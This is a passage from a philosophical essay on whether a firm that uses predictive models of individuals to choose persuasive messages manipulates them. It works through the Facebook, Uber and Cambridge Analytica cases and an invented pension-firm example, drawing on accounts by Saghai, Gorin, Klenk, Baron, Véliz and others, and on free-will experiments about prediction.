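In May 2017, an Australian newspaper reported that it had obtained an internal Facebook strategy document. It said the document described how Facebook could tell from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt stressed, anxious or useless, and how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider the practice manipulative "beyond any doubt", but they leave open whether Facebook engaged in it. The evidence they cite doesn't establish that any advertiser reached a teenager this way, let alone that it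 worked. Yeung recounts that Facebook did alter the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them, to see whether other people's emotions would affect what they posted, but that experiment didn't try to reach people when they were vulnerable.

Uber's steering of its drivers is far better documented. A *New York Times* reporter interviewed several dozen current and former Uber officials, drivers and social scientists, and academic researchers had collected some of the messages that drivers received. When a driver tried to log off, the app might show a message that he was $10 short of earning $330, an arbitrary target. The app also lined up his next ride before he had finished the current one, and showed him maps that mixed actual and predicted demand.

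Of these practices, Susser and colleagues count only the maps as clearly manipulative, because the maps misled drivers. Drivers probably understand the automatic queue. The log-off message plays on people's attachment to goals, but Susser and colleagues don't count it as manipulation either, because it is neither hidden nor much targeted. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly tied the earnings target to a driver's upcoming bills.

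Predicting a driver's response would change the verdict only in that imagined version of the Uber case. The maps involved forecasts of where passengers would want rides, not how drivers would respond.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for its work around the 2016 US presidential election. A few hundred thousand Facebook users took a personality quiz for a few dollars each. The quiz also gave access to data from their friends' accounts, possibly as many as 87 million, through a feature Facebook has since removed. The company said it had psychological profiles of about 220 million American voters, and its chief executive claimed it could predict the personality of every adult in the country. A co-founder who became a whistleblower said the company had targeted people's "inner demons".

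Good evidence supported the claims about data collection, but the claims about what Cambridge Analytica could do with the data came mostly from its own sales talk and from a former insider. Susser and colleagues say that the company is known to have engaged in manipulative practices and that their effectiveness is a mystery, but elsewhere in the same article they call it incontrovertible that the practices worked "at some level". Their evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Even an accurate personality profile is not itself a prediction of how someone will respond to a message, and how well it works to tailor messages to personality is a separate question.

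These cases support the view less than its defenders suggest. The best-documented manipulation among them, Uber's maps, did not require a model of the people it misled. For the cases that did involve searching for personal weaknesses, the evidence was largely companies' own claims about what they could do.

### Why a nudge fitted to one person may be harder to resist

Thaler and Sunstein said that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid" but admitted that they had no clear definition of this. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, tries to supply one. On his account, a person can easily resist an influence when:

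1. she is able to become aware of the pressure on her;
2. she is able to hold back the response that it triggers; and
3. neither the influence nor her circumstances make it significantly harder for her to do these things.

Saghai calls an influence a behavioural prod instead of a nudge if it works through quick, shallow thinking and isn't easy to resist. His examples of influences that people can resist, but not easily, include a television advertisement that shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice reads out a medicine's side effects.

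Saghai lists several things that typically weaken resistance, including time pressure, stress, fatigue and anxiety. The countdown creates time pressure, and the firm chooses a bad night, when it can expect the person to be stressed, tired and anxious. So the countdown is a prod under Saghai's definition, although it could be a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's original one.

Personalizing a nudge can also make it harder to notice. Saghai draws on psychological research suggesting that the mind checks for conflicts between what a person wants and what she is about to do, and can alert her even to an undisclosed influence. But people are less likely to scrutinize a response that feels right, and a message built around Mara's own habits and worries will presumably feel right to her more often than a standard one. She also gets less help from other people. When a supermarket puts sweets beside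 every till, parents complain to each other and newspapers write about it, but if only Mara gets a certain message at a certain hour, she can't discuss it with anyone else who received it.

For policies that apply to groups, Saghai counts an influence as easy to resist if the average person could easily resist it. This standard makes sense for a cafeteria, but a firm that can predict each customer's state could meet it while defeating its purpose. Suppose that on any given evening, 5% of customers are too tired or upset to resist a countdown easily. If the firm sends the countdown to 1,000 customers on one evening, about 50 of them will be in that state, and the average customer will easily resist it. But if these evenings are spread evenly across customers, each customer has about 18 of them a year. A firm that could recognize them could send the same countdown to all 1,000 customers, each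 on an evening when she was least able to resist it.

Continual readjustment makes this worse, because Mara has to resist every version of the message and the firm needs only one to work. If each of ten versions has a 10% chance of moving her, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

She might find any one of them easy to resist.

An influence that is hard to notice can still be easy to resist. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that someone may easily resist a nudge even if she couldn't easily become aware of the relevant facts about it. For example, a person who dislikes cake will walk past it however the cafeteria displays it. Saghai, replying to critics, reworded his own condition to emphasize influences and circumstances that undermine resistance. If this is right,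 being hidden and being hard to resist are separate complaints about an influence. Mara could complain that the countdown was hard to resist even if she guessed why it came when it did.

### Guilt trips and other open influence

The view's least convincing claim is that manipulation has to be hidden. Guilt trips and nagging are often obvious to their victims. Benn and Lazar deny that manipulation must be covert, and Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion.

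Susser and colleagues reply that Gorin's employee isn't manipulating his colleague, because she knows what he is doing. In their view, he has coerced her if she can't resist, and she has simply acted on a bad reason if she can resist but doesn't. In the shorter article, they suggest that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing.

Neither reply is persuasive. They define coercion as taking away someone's acceptable options, and a colleague who offers her a drink leaves her the option of refusing it. And the employee can't have failed to hide his strategy if he never tried to hide it. It is more plausible that hidden influence is one kind of manipulation among others. This change would also let the view cover some uses of prediction that it now misses. For example, a firm could use a model to find the customers who give in to guilt trips,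 then guilt-trip them quite openly.

Susser and colleagues think that hidden influence undermines autonomy, because a person can't deliberate competently about an influence she doesn't know about, or fully endorse the decision that results. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, answer that someone can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated, and that only empirical testing could show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. They may be right about Mara, since one lapse on a bad night hardly stops her from running her own life. She could still complain that the firm used her tiredness against her.

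### Weaknesses and good reasons

It is also unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Susser and colleagues mention fears and anxieties, but also hopes, desires and material circumstances, which together cover nearly everything an influencer could use to steer someone. Mara hopes for a comfortable retirement, and the fair comparison of fees appeals to that hope. If appealing to it exploits a vulnerability, so does almost any persuasion that suits its audience. The doctor who spares a patient the statistics so that he keeps listening would also be exploiting a vulnerability. She might be doing it covertly, since he may not know why she chose those words.

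Defenders have two replies. They can say that patients generally assume that doctors choose their words to suit them, so the doctor isn't hiding anything important. This works for the doctor, but it makes manipulation depend on what people have come to expect. If everyone assumed that companies time their offers to catch people at their weakest, the timing would no longer be hidden, and a nasty practice would become less manipulative just by becoming common. (Whether telling people about a practice removes the objection to it is a harder question.)

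The better reply is to keep "vulnerability" in its narrower sense, which excludes responding to good reasons. The patient then has no complaint against his doctor, because she gave him good reasons in a form he could take in. But this brings the view closer to Noggle's. The view was supposed to explain manipulation by its hiddenness, without any standard for what people ought to believe or want, and it now needs such a standard to distinguish weaknesses from ordinary concerns.

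With this restriction, an accurate forecast isn't always a forecast of weakness. The firm's model may predict Mara's response to a clear comparison from her good reasons, as a friend would. The firm can't tell which kind of forecast it has from the probability alone, but it could learn more by varying the conditions. Suppose the model gives Mara a 0.30 chance of moving unprompted at any time, a 0.80 chance if the countdown arrives on a bad night, and a 0.45 chance if it arrives on a quiet Saturday morning. Her uplift is 0.50 at night and 0.15 in the morning. The fund, the fees and the deadline are the same in both cases, so 0.35 of the uplift at night comes from the hour or her state of mind, neither of which is a reason to move a pension.

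### The countdown and the personal example

On this view, the forecast behind the countdown turns pressure into manipulation, even if the wording stays the same. If the firm sent the same countdown to every customer at noon, with a real deadline, Susser and colleagues would presumably treat it like Uber's log-off message, as pressure that people can recognize. When the firm uses its model to wait for Mara's bad night, part of the influence is hidden from her, and that part depends on her exhaustion. Someone who thinks a forecast is only knowledge could answer that choosing the night is an action, separate from the forecast. That is true, but the firm needed the forecast to choose the night, and anyone who judged the countdown by its wording alone would miss what was wrong with it.

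The personal example could exploit a hidden weakness, depending on what it shows and how the firm chose it. Suppose it shows Mara what she would have saved in fees since she started her present job. She can see that the example is about her, the firm took the date from her pension records, and the example makes a true comparison easier to understand. The firm does nothing wrong by predicting that this will raise her chance of moving from 0.40 to 0.55. But suppose the example is about a woman whose mother ran out of money in a care home. The firm chose it after inferring from Mara's searches that this had happened to her own mother, and Mara thinks the resemblance is a coincidence. The fees are still accurate, but much of the extra 0.15 may now come from a fear that the firm searched for, and she can't allow for the firm's part in it because she doesn't know about it.

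The strict definition counts any hidden influence as manipulative, so even an example about fees would qualify if Mara couldn't easily tell that the firm had fitted it to her. That is too harsh if the fitting only helped her understand the figures. It is more reasonable to condemn a forecast only when the firm uses it to target a weakness and relies on her not noticing. But this standard gives no grounds for objecting to a firm that sends Mara the honest example only because its model ranked that message highest, and would have sent her the one about the care home if that had ranked highest instead.

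## Choosing words by their predicted effect instead of by reasons

Even if nothing is wrong with the message Mara reads, the fault may lie in how the firm picked it. On several philosophers' accounts of manipulation, a firm could manipulate someone with a message that would be innocent coming from somebody else. Most of these accounts rely on the idea of reason-tracking. An influencer tracks reasons if she chooses how to influence someone by whether it shows him his real reasons, and not only by whether it works. Accurate forecasts matter on this view because they make it easy to choose only by what works.

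### Two firms with the same model

Suppose that two firms, Alder and Birch, have the same accurate model of Mara and the same three messages. The personal example is the honest one, about what she would have saved in fees since she started her present job. Alder sends whichever message has the highest uplift. Birch first discards any message that gives Mara no good reason to move, then sends whichever of the others has the highest uplift. If *M* is the set of all the messages and *R* is the set of those that give her a good reason, then:

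Alder sends the message in *M* with the highest uplift
Birch sends the message in *R* with the highest uplift

Birch discards the countdown, because a deadline is at most a reason to decide quickly. With the original probabilities, Alder sends the countdown and Birch sends the personal example. Out of 100 people like Mara, 80 would move to Alder and 55 to Birch, so Birch would gain 25 fewer customers by refusing to use the countdown. Now suppose Mara is harder to rush, and the countdown would move her with a probability of only 0.35.

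| | Gives a good reason? | Uplift if the countdown moves her with probability 0.80 | Uplift if it moves her with probability 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Personal example | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Countdown | No | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Alder sends** | | Countdown | Personal example |
| **Birch sends** | | Personal example | Personal example |

When the countdown works badly, both firms send Mara the same letter. But Alder would return to the countdown as soon as the model predicted that the countdown had more than a 0.55 chance of success. Is Alder still manipulating her when it sends the personal example?

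### Good reasons used as levers

In a 1995 paper on politics, the philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Alder fits this description. It sends Mara the figures about fees because they influence her, and it would send her a horoscope instead if that influenced her more.

However, Mills also defined a manipulator as someone who offers reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. The fee savings are a good reason, and Alder hasn't disguised anything. So Alder thinks like a manipulator, as Mills describes one, but using the personal example doesn't manipulate Mara by Mills's definition.

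In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) concludes that someone can manipulate a person using nothing but sound arguments. If manipulators care only about what works, they will use good reasons whenever good reasons work better. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She reasoned well throughout and had good grounds to trust him, but if she later read about the plot in his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her.

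In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She learns from pollsters which policies are popular, argues persuasively for them, wins, and then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons for what they did.

These cases don't quite settle the question about Alder, because both manipulators have a hidden plan, and that may be why their conduct seems manipulative. Mara knows that Alder only wants her pension. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* has a closer case. Carlos, who has just had a poor performance review, tells his boss that her restructuring of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had thought it was a disaster. His boss has a mild complaint against him, because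 she will probably take the compliment as a sign of what he thinks of her work, when he chose it only to please her.

According to the draft, an honest persuader, unlike a manipulator, will normally stop if she realises halfway through that her argument is unsound, even if her listener hasn't noticed and still agrees. She wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. Alder would carry on, because it judges an argument only by whether it works.

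Gorin thinks influence can fail to track reasons in several ways, and which one applies to Alder depends on what the firm believes and wants. If Alder thinks Mara has no good reason to move, it is trying to get her to do something unreasonable. If it thinks she has good reasons but doesn't care about them, she may decide well, but only by luck. Or Alder may sincerely want her to have a better pension, and send the countdown because nothing else will get her to act. Gorin calls this paternalistic manipulation, where the goal tracks her reasons but the method doesn't. So on his account, Alder manipulates Mara with the honest example unless it sends the example partly because she has good reasons to move.

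### Recklessness and carelessness

Marcia Baron argues in a 2014 essay that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he gets her to do it. He doesn't have to intend to mislead her or think of himself as manipulating anyone. In criminal law, people act recklessly if they knowingly run an unjustified risk, so a driver can be reckless without wanting to hit anyone or actually hitting anyone.

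Alder is reckless in this sense if its managers know that the top-ranked message will sometimes exploit a customer's exhaustion, and they send it without checking. If the top-ranked message turns out to be the honest example, Alder is like a driver who speeds through a village without hitting anyone. It isn't obvious from Baron's account whether Alder has then manipulated Mara or only acted in a way that was likely to manipulate someone.

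Her earlier work suggests that Alder has a bad character either way. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to influence people too much or in the wrong way. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the vice of excess is too broad to define manipulation. If someone keeps pressing good arguments on a person who has asked him to stop, he is influencing her too much, but he isn't manipulating her.

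Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, requires less of the manipulator than Baron does. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, meaning that the influencer doesn't care whether her method reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what his reasons support because he recognises them. It can do so through feelings as well as arguments. The influencer needn't be aware of any risk. For example, someone who sulks until his partner gives in may never have thought about what he is doing.

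Klenk sets two conditions that an influencer must meet to avoid manipulating someone. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. If her method had not revealed reasons to the target, she would have chosen a different one.
2. The method she chooses does reveal reasons to the target.

Birch meets both conditions. Alder fails the second when it sends the countdown. When it sends the personal example, it meets the second, because the example shows Mara a reason to move, but it seems to fail the first, since it would have sent something that revealed no reasons if that had worked better.

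But the first condition, taken literally, concerns something slightly different, namely what Alder would have done if the personal example itself had revealed no reasons. That depends on Mara. Suppose the countdown would move her with probability 0.35, and she is so sensible that replacing the fee figures with a charming but irrelevant anecdote would cut the example's chance of success from 0.55 to 0.32. Alder would then have sent the fair comparison, which has a 0.40 chance of success. It would have chosen a different method, as the condition requires, but only because that method was the most likely to work on Mara, and not because it cared about her reasons.

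The condition works better if it requires that the influencer would have chosen a different method *even if the original one had worked just as well*. Alder fails, because it would send an anecdote that moved Mara with probability 0.55, and Birch passes. The extra clause also helps with Klenk's puzzle about someone like Mr Spock, whom people could influence only with written proofs. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him. The extra clause allows for this, because an influencer could send him a valid proof while being willing to send nonsense if that would work.

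### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, doesn't think any condition of this kind will separate manipulation from other influence. Reasoned and unreasoned influence are usually mixed, as when a doctor gives good advice in a reassuring voice. On his view, people call an influence manipulation when they see it as like operating a machine, a metaphor he calls mechanification.

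The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several features that affect how well the metaphor fits, including getting into the target's head, intending to influence her mechanically, exploiting her vulnerabilities, hiding what one is doing, having effects on her that she doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. When Alder sends the countdown on a bad night, it has nearly all of these features. When it sends the honest example, it has still got into her head and still intends to influence her mechanically, but it exploits no weakness and probably does nothing she would mind. Cohen would presumably call the countdown a clear case of manipulation and the honest example a faint one. Even Birch might count as very slightly manipulative, as Ana did.

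The metaphor has some appeal because Alder's procedure is a lot like operating a machine. An employee enters the options, reads off the highest number and presses send. But Mara sees only a helpful letter about fees. If manipulation depends on how people perceive an influence, the employee's perception seems a better guide than Mara's, because he knows how Alder chose the letter. This brings Cohen's account closer to Gorin's and Klenk's than it first appears, although Cohen takes the charge less seriously than they do.

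### Whether predicting someone is disrespectful

Klenk writes that manipulators treat people like automatons that sometimes happen to "run on" reasons. If treating people this way is what insults them, perhaps a firm insults Mara just by building a model of her, whatever it then sends her.

The best-known description of such an attitude is in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. People normally resent each other's insults, feel grateful for each other's kindness and argue when they disagree. Strawson contrasted this with the "objective attitude" of seeing a person as something to manage, treat or train. He thought someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to another person can talk and even negotiate with her, but can only pretend to reason with her.

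This description fits well with what Alder does when it sends the honest example. It gives Mara a reason, but it isn't reasoning with her, because anything she said about fees could change only what it sends next.

But Strawson's argument doesn't imply that predicting people is disrespectful. He was writing about determinism, the theory that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people do. He argued that even if determinism were true, people would not have to give up resentment and gratitude, and in practice couldn't. If so, being able to predict someone is no reason to stop treating her as a person. A man may know exactly how his wife will react to bad news and still argue with her about it and care what she says.

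The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more suspicious of prediction. In a 2021 *Wired* article, she argued that forecasting people as we forecast the weather treats them like things. Respecting someone partly means recognising that they can change themselves and their circumstances. An institution that decides what someone will do before they do it, and treats them accordingly, denies them the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

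This objection is strongest when a forecast replaces the person's own answer. If a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts that the applicant will default, she never gets to show that she would have repaid it. Mara is in a better position when Birch writes to her. The model gives her a 0.55 chance of moving, and she can ignore the letter if she is one of the 45 in 100 who stay. Véliz's worry applies more to the people whom influencers give up on. If a doctor is certain that a patient will never stop smoking and so stops mentioning it, he loses one of his chances to prove her wrong.

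Another argument is that the firm uses Mara as a "mere means", in Kant's phrase. Jongepier and Wieland make this argument about political microtargeting, the practice of tailoring political messages to individuals, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They want to criticise microtargeting without having to show that it changes votes, so they look at the attitude of the party or company, using a test from the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld. Under this test, someone who uses another person treats her as a mere means unless he makes his use of her conditional on her genuine consent, as a matter of moral principle. Jongepier and Wieland allow him to have selfish motives as well.

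Jongepier and Wieland illustrate the test with an imaginary company that profiles people's moral principles to get a fascist elected. The company asks users for permission, and one of them, Frank, sincerely agrees after careful thought. But the company doesn't care whether anyone agrees, and would laugh if it heard about Frank. They conclude that it used Frank as a mere means, even though he consented.

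Alder needs Mara to agree to move her pension. It treats her agreement as a signature to obtain and doesn't care whether she has made up her own mind. On this test, it uses her as a mere means when it sends the countdown, and arguably also when it sends the honest example. Birch has the same forecast, so the forecast doesn't make the difference. Still, a firm that predicts Mara would agree may be tempted not to ask her, even though predicting her agreement isn't asking for it. Jongepier and Wieland accept that two lost hikers may follow a stranger back to the path without asking, because she would obviously agree. They add that if the hikers are men and the stranger is a woman alone, the men should ask her.

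### The teacher's forecast

The teacher who knows which explanation of fractions will make sense to a pupil is a good test of these arguments, because she also chooses her words by their predicted effect. Suppose she thinks a diagram would give him a 0.4 chance of understanding how to divide fractions, and a problem about cutting ribbon would give him a 0.7 chance. Teaching him a rhyme for the rule would give him a 0.9 chance of getting the answers right on Friday, but only a 0.1 chance of understanding them.

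The teacher uses the ribbon if she wants her pupil to understand why the method works, and the rhyme if she cares only about Friday's marks. She makes the same forecasts in both cases. So neither predicting someone's response nor choosing words by that prediction is disrespectful in itself. Whether it is disrespectful depends on which response the influencer wants. When the teacher picks the ribbon, her forecast helps her reason with her pupil. She could still wrong him in the way Véliz describes if she were so sure he would never understand fractions that she didn't try to explain them.

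Birch isn't quite like this teacher, because after ruling out messages that give Mara no good reason to move, it chooses among the rest by how likely she is to move, not by whether she will understand. Suppose that moving would save her $4,000 in fees, but her old fund charges $1,500 to leave. The probability that she moves is 0.45 if the personal example mentions the charge and 0.55 if it doesn't. Both versions give her a good reason to move, since she would still be $2,500 better off. Birch therefore picks the version that leaves out the charge.

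Jongepier and Wieland discuss a similar problem in politics. A politician uses advertisements to tell Alice, who dislikes immigrants, that he will limit immigration, and to tell Bob, who is more progressive, that he will fight discrimination against immigrants at work. Both statements may be true, and each gives its reader a reason to vote for him, but neither reader can tell which promise he would put first. Jongepier and Wieland consider this a way of tricking voters. They don't reject all tailoring, since a party might tailor its messages to address people as citizens with their own values and concerns.

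Birch therefore needs a stricter filter. Klenk also describes the manipulator as not caring whether her methods help targets assess their situation adequately, and a letter that hides a $1,500 charge doesn't help the reader do this. If Birch discards such letters too, its uplift from the personal example falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Honest tailoring would still do better than the fair comparison, which would give an uplift of 0.10.

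Even with a stricter filter, somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes many kinds, including moral and prudential reasons, and reasons a person actually has or only believes she has. Suppose Mara would rather not invest in tobacco, and the cheaper fund does. Birch might sincerely think that only fees matter and send her a letter about fees. It would be trying to track her reasons and doing it badly, which seems much less like manipulation than what Alder does.

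### Judging the motive instead of the influence

One objection is that this view makes manipulation depend on the influencer's motives and not on the influence. When the countdown works badly, Alder and Birch send the same letter, so it seems strange to say that only one of them manipulates Mara. This is the same argument as the one about Ana and Ben, except that the firms have the same knowledge and differ only in what they would have been willing to send.

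The objection gets stronger when applied to ordinary business. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine manipulates nobody, even if he doesn't care about the goals of the people who pass it. But suppose he listed the real benefits only because they sold more medicine, and would have put up a misleading poster if that had sold more. By Klenk's first condition, at least with the extra clause, he manipulates everyone who reads the truthful poster. Many marketers are probably like him, and it is hard to believe that all their truthful posters are manipulative.

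Defenders can reply that they are judging a rule for choosing messages, which is more than a private feeling. Even if the people running Alder wished Mara well, under its rule they would still send her the countdown on the day it ranked highest. An auditor could test this without knowing anyone's intentions, by raising the forecast for a message that gives no reason, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the firm sends it. Klenk thinks this is a practical advantage of his account, because investigators can model what an influencer would have done more easily than they can prove what it intended.

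This is a good reply as far as Alder's conduct is concerned. Suppose Alder writes to 1,000 customers, and the countdown ranks highest for 400 of them. The other 600 get honest letters, but they have some reason to object to the rule because it put them at risk. A change in their circumstances could have led Alder to send them the countdown too.

Alder can have acted manipulatively without having manipulated those 600 people. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that "manipulation" can mean what an influencer does or what happens to the target, and that the two need separate accounts. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. When Alder sends the honest example, the fee savings explain why Mara moves, and she would have received the same letter from a firm that cared about her reasons. Alder's carelessness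 doesn't seem to explain what she did. Klenk doesn't discuss a case like hers, but it is reasonable to say that Alder acted manipulatively and that Mara was not manipulated. The same applies to the marketer and his customers.

The charge against Alder is also fairly mild in such a case. Klenk doesn't think careless influence is always wrong, and mentions lovers, and parents who often just want a small child to do something. How much the carelessness matters seems to depend on whether the target was relying on the influencer to choose by reasons. Mara expects a firm to send her whatever sells. If she had asked an independent adviser which fund to choose, and he had recommended the right one only because it paid him the highest commission, she would have a much more serious complaint, even though his advice was good. She would have taken his recommendation as evidence that the fund suited her,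 but a recommendation made only for the commission isn't evidence of that.

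## Prediction as control over what people do

Suppose Birch now sends only honest letters that help Mara judge the fund. On the view that prediction can be a form of control, she may still have a complaint if Birch's model is good enough, because the firm may then decide whether she moves. Accuracy matters in itself on this view, whereas on the other views accurate prediction is objectionable only when it helps a firm do something else wrong, such as exploit a weakness.

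### Three kinds of customer

Suppose a firm has three equally common types of customer. Savers move their pensions only if they see a comparison of fees. Planners move only if they see an example from their own lives. Worriers move only if they read how the law would protect their money if the fund's manager went bankrupt. The firm has a letter for each type, and all three letters are true and give a good reason to move. It can send each customer only one letter, and nobody moves without one.

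A firm that guesses has a one in three chance of sending any given customer the right letter. A firm that identifies her type with probability *q* succeeds with probability *q*. If it wants her to stay, it sends her nothing and she stays. So:

P(she moves | the firm wants her to move) = *q*
P(she moves | the firm wants her to stay) = 0

The firm's wish therefore makes a difference of *q* to the probability that she moves. The table shows the effect for 300 customers, 100 of each type.

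| | Savers who move | Planners who move | Worriers who move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sends everyone the fee comparison | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| It identifies types correctly 80% of the time | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| It always identifies types correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| It always identifies them but wants nobody to move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone gets the fee comparison, whether a customer moves depends on her own character, but when the firm always identifies her type, it depends only on what the firm wants. She still moves for a good reason, but if different reasons had appealed to her, the firm would have given her those instead and she would still have moved.

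A firm could get the same control without predicting anything by sending each customer all three letters in turn, since every customer would eventually move. If it could send only two, two thirds would. Trial and error works as well as a forecast as long as people don't lose patience, so accuracy matters most to an influencer who gets only one chance.

The example also assumes that some honest letter will work on everybody. Suppose the fund would be a bad choice for another 100 customers, and any honest letter would help them see this. A firm that sends only honest letters can't get them to choose the fund, however well it knows them. Alder could get some of them to choose it by using a countdown.

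This limit doesn't help much when a choice is close. Suppose two funds, Red and Blue, are about equally good, and each has some real advantage that would win over each type of customer. With a perfect model of its customers, a firm could get all 300 into Red or all 300 into Blue without writing anything false. The firm would decide which fund they chose, because their own reasons don't settle it. Birch's stricter filter would probably rule out a letter that mentioned only Red's advantages, because such a letter wouldn't help anyone compare the two. If every letter had to describe both funds fairly, the firm could still choose the order and emphasis, but it would presumably have much less control.

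### The goddess who plans a theft

Philosophers of free will have discussed a far more extreme case of control through prediction. Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a particular event, in one version a theft, to happen thirty years later. Diana works out how to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Manny, who finds a wallet at the right moment and decides to keep the money. Manny deliberates first, and nobody forces him. Another man, Danny, lives exactly the same life and also keeps the money, but his parents conceived him in the ordinary way.

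Some philosophers argue that Manny isn't free, and that Danny can't be free either, because earlier events made both men's choices inevitable. In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias replied that the two men's actions have different sources. They proposed that the source of an action is the cause most robustly related to it. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick distinguish two kinds of robustness in this proposal. A cause is reliable if many different changes to it would predictably change the result. It is stable if it would still produce the result in many different circumstances.

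Manny's theft differs from Danny's because it has a more stable cause than his own decision, namely Diana's plan. If a police officer had appeared, Danny would have left the wallet alone, and so would Manny as Diana actually made him. But Diana would have foreseen the officer and made Manny slightly differently, so that he still took the wallet. Her plan would therefore lead to the theft in more circumstances than Manny's decision would. On the 2017 account, that makes Diana the source of Manny's theft, whereas Danny is the source of his own.

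A firm with a perfect model resembles Diana on a small scale. If Mara had been a worrier instead of a planner, the firm would have sent a different letter and she would still have moved. Her move is more stably connected to the firm's wish than to any of her own reasons. By this standard, the firm seems to be the source of her decision even though its letter was honest.

But stability doesn't settle who is responsible. Tierney and Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin. The boss's decision is the more stable cause of the murder, because he could hire someone else if she failed. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she chooses the time and the method. They find it natural to hold both responsible. In another of their cases, a driver who isn't paying attention crashes at a pothole. The crash is still his fault, even though the pothole might have led to a crash in more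 circumstances than his inattention would.

As with the boss and the assassin, it seems more accurate to say that Mara and the firm both decide. She moves because an example from her own life shows her what she would save, and the firm made sure she would read that example. The firm's control doesn't mean that she failed to make up her own mind.

### Foreseeing an act and arranging it

Deery and Nahmias explain in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that Diana has to predict what would happen under different changes to the egg and then make the change that gets her what she wants. If Manny were going to steal the money anyway, she would only be predicting the theft. Likewise, a firm is only predicting if it foresees that a customer will move unprompted and leaves her alone. It may have had a letter ready in case she hesitated, but it did nothing to bring about her decision.

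Deery and Nahmias also argue that nobody could do what Diana does in a universe like ours, even if it is deterministic. No information travels faster than light, so she can't know at the start about everything that might later interfere with her plan. They illustrate this with a chain of 5,000 dominoes, timed to trip a switch that lights a New Year sign after 500 seconds. A solar flare leaves the sun just as the first domino falls, and its radiation reaches Earth in time to disable the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare at the start. This is a serious obstacle to planning a theft thirty years ahead, but much less of one for a firm that needs to look only a few days ahead. Deery and Nahmias accept that people can predict some near-future events fairly confidently, especially when they can adjust what they do along the way.

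*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) tested whether ordinary people think perfect prediction threatens free will. Participants read about future brain scanners that could predict every decision from earlier brain activity. In one version the technology could only predict decisions, and in another it also allowed manipulation. Most participants thought people still had free will and responsibility under perfect prediction, but not under manipulation. The pattern was similar when the researchers stressed that the mind is physical, and when they replaced the scanners with mind-readers.

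Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, report how students responded to a scenario of this kind. A woman called Jill wears a scanner for a month, and neuroscientists predict her every decision before she is aware of making it, including her attempts to trick them. They correctly predict her votes for president and governor. Of the 122 students whose answers the researchers analysed, 91% agreed that she voted for governor of her own free will, and 90.2% that she was responsible for her vote. Only about a fifth thought that her reasons had no effect on what she did during the experiment.

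Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists could also alter Jill's brain activity and did so for one of her votes. For that vote, 80.2% said she lacked free will and 74.3% said she wasn't responsible. For the vote that the neuroscientists predicted but left alone, 74.3% said she acted freely, compared with 91% in the version where the neuroscientists couldn't alter her brain activity.

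The drop from 91% to 74.3% is the best evidence in these studies for the control view, because it suggests that power over someone can matter to people even when nobody uses it. But participants may simply have doubted that the neuroscientists left that vote alone. The figures also come from separate studies, so some of the difference could be due to who took part.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubt that participants in these experiments imagined perfect prediction. They randomly assigned people to the prediction or manipulation scenario and analysed 102 responses. In the prediction scenario, 94% said that Jill chose freely, compared with none in the manipulation scenario. But of those who said she chose freely, 69% thought that she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted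 her vote. When asked whether she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision, 84% said yes. Rose and colleagues conclude that people read their own belief in undetermined choice into the story.

Some participants may have meant only that nothing would have stopped Jill from voting differently if she had wanted to, which is compatible with a perfect forecast. But if Rose and colleagues are right, the experiments don't show that people are comfortable with *perfect* prediction. The experiments may still be relevant to Mara's case, since no firm predicts its customers perfectly.

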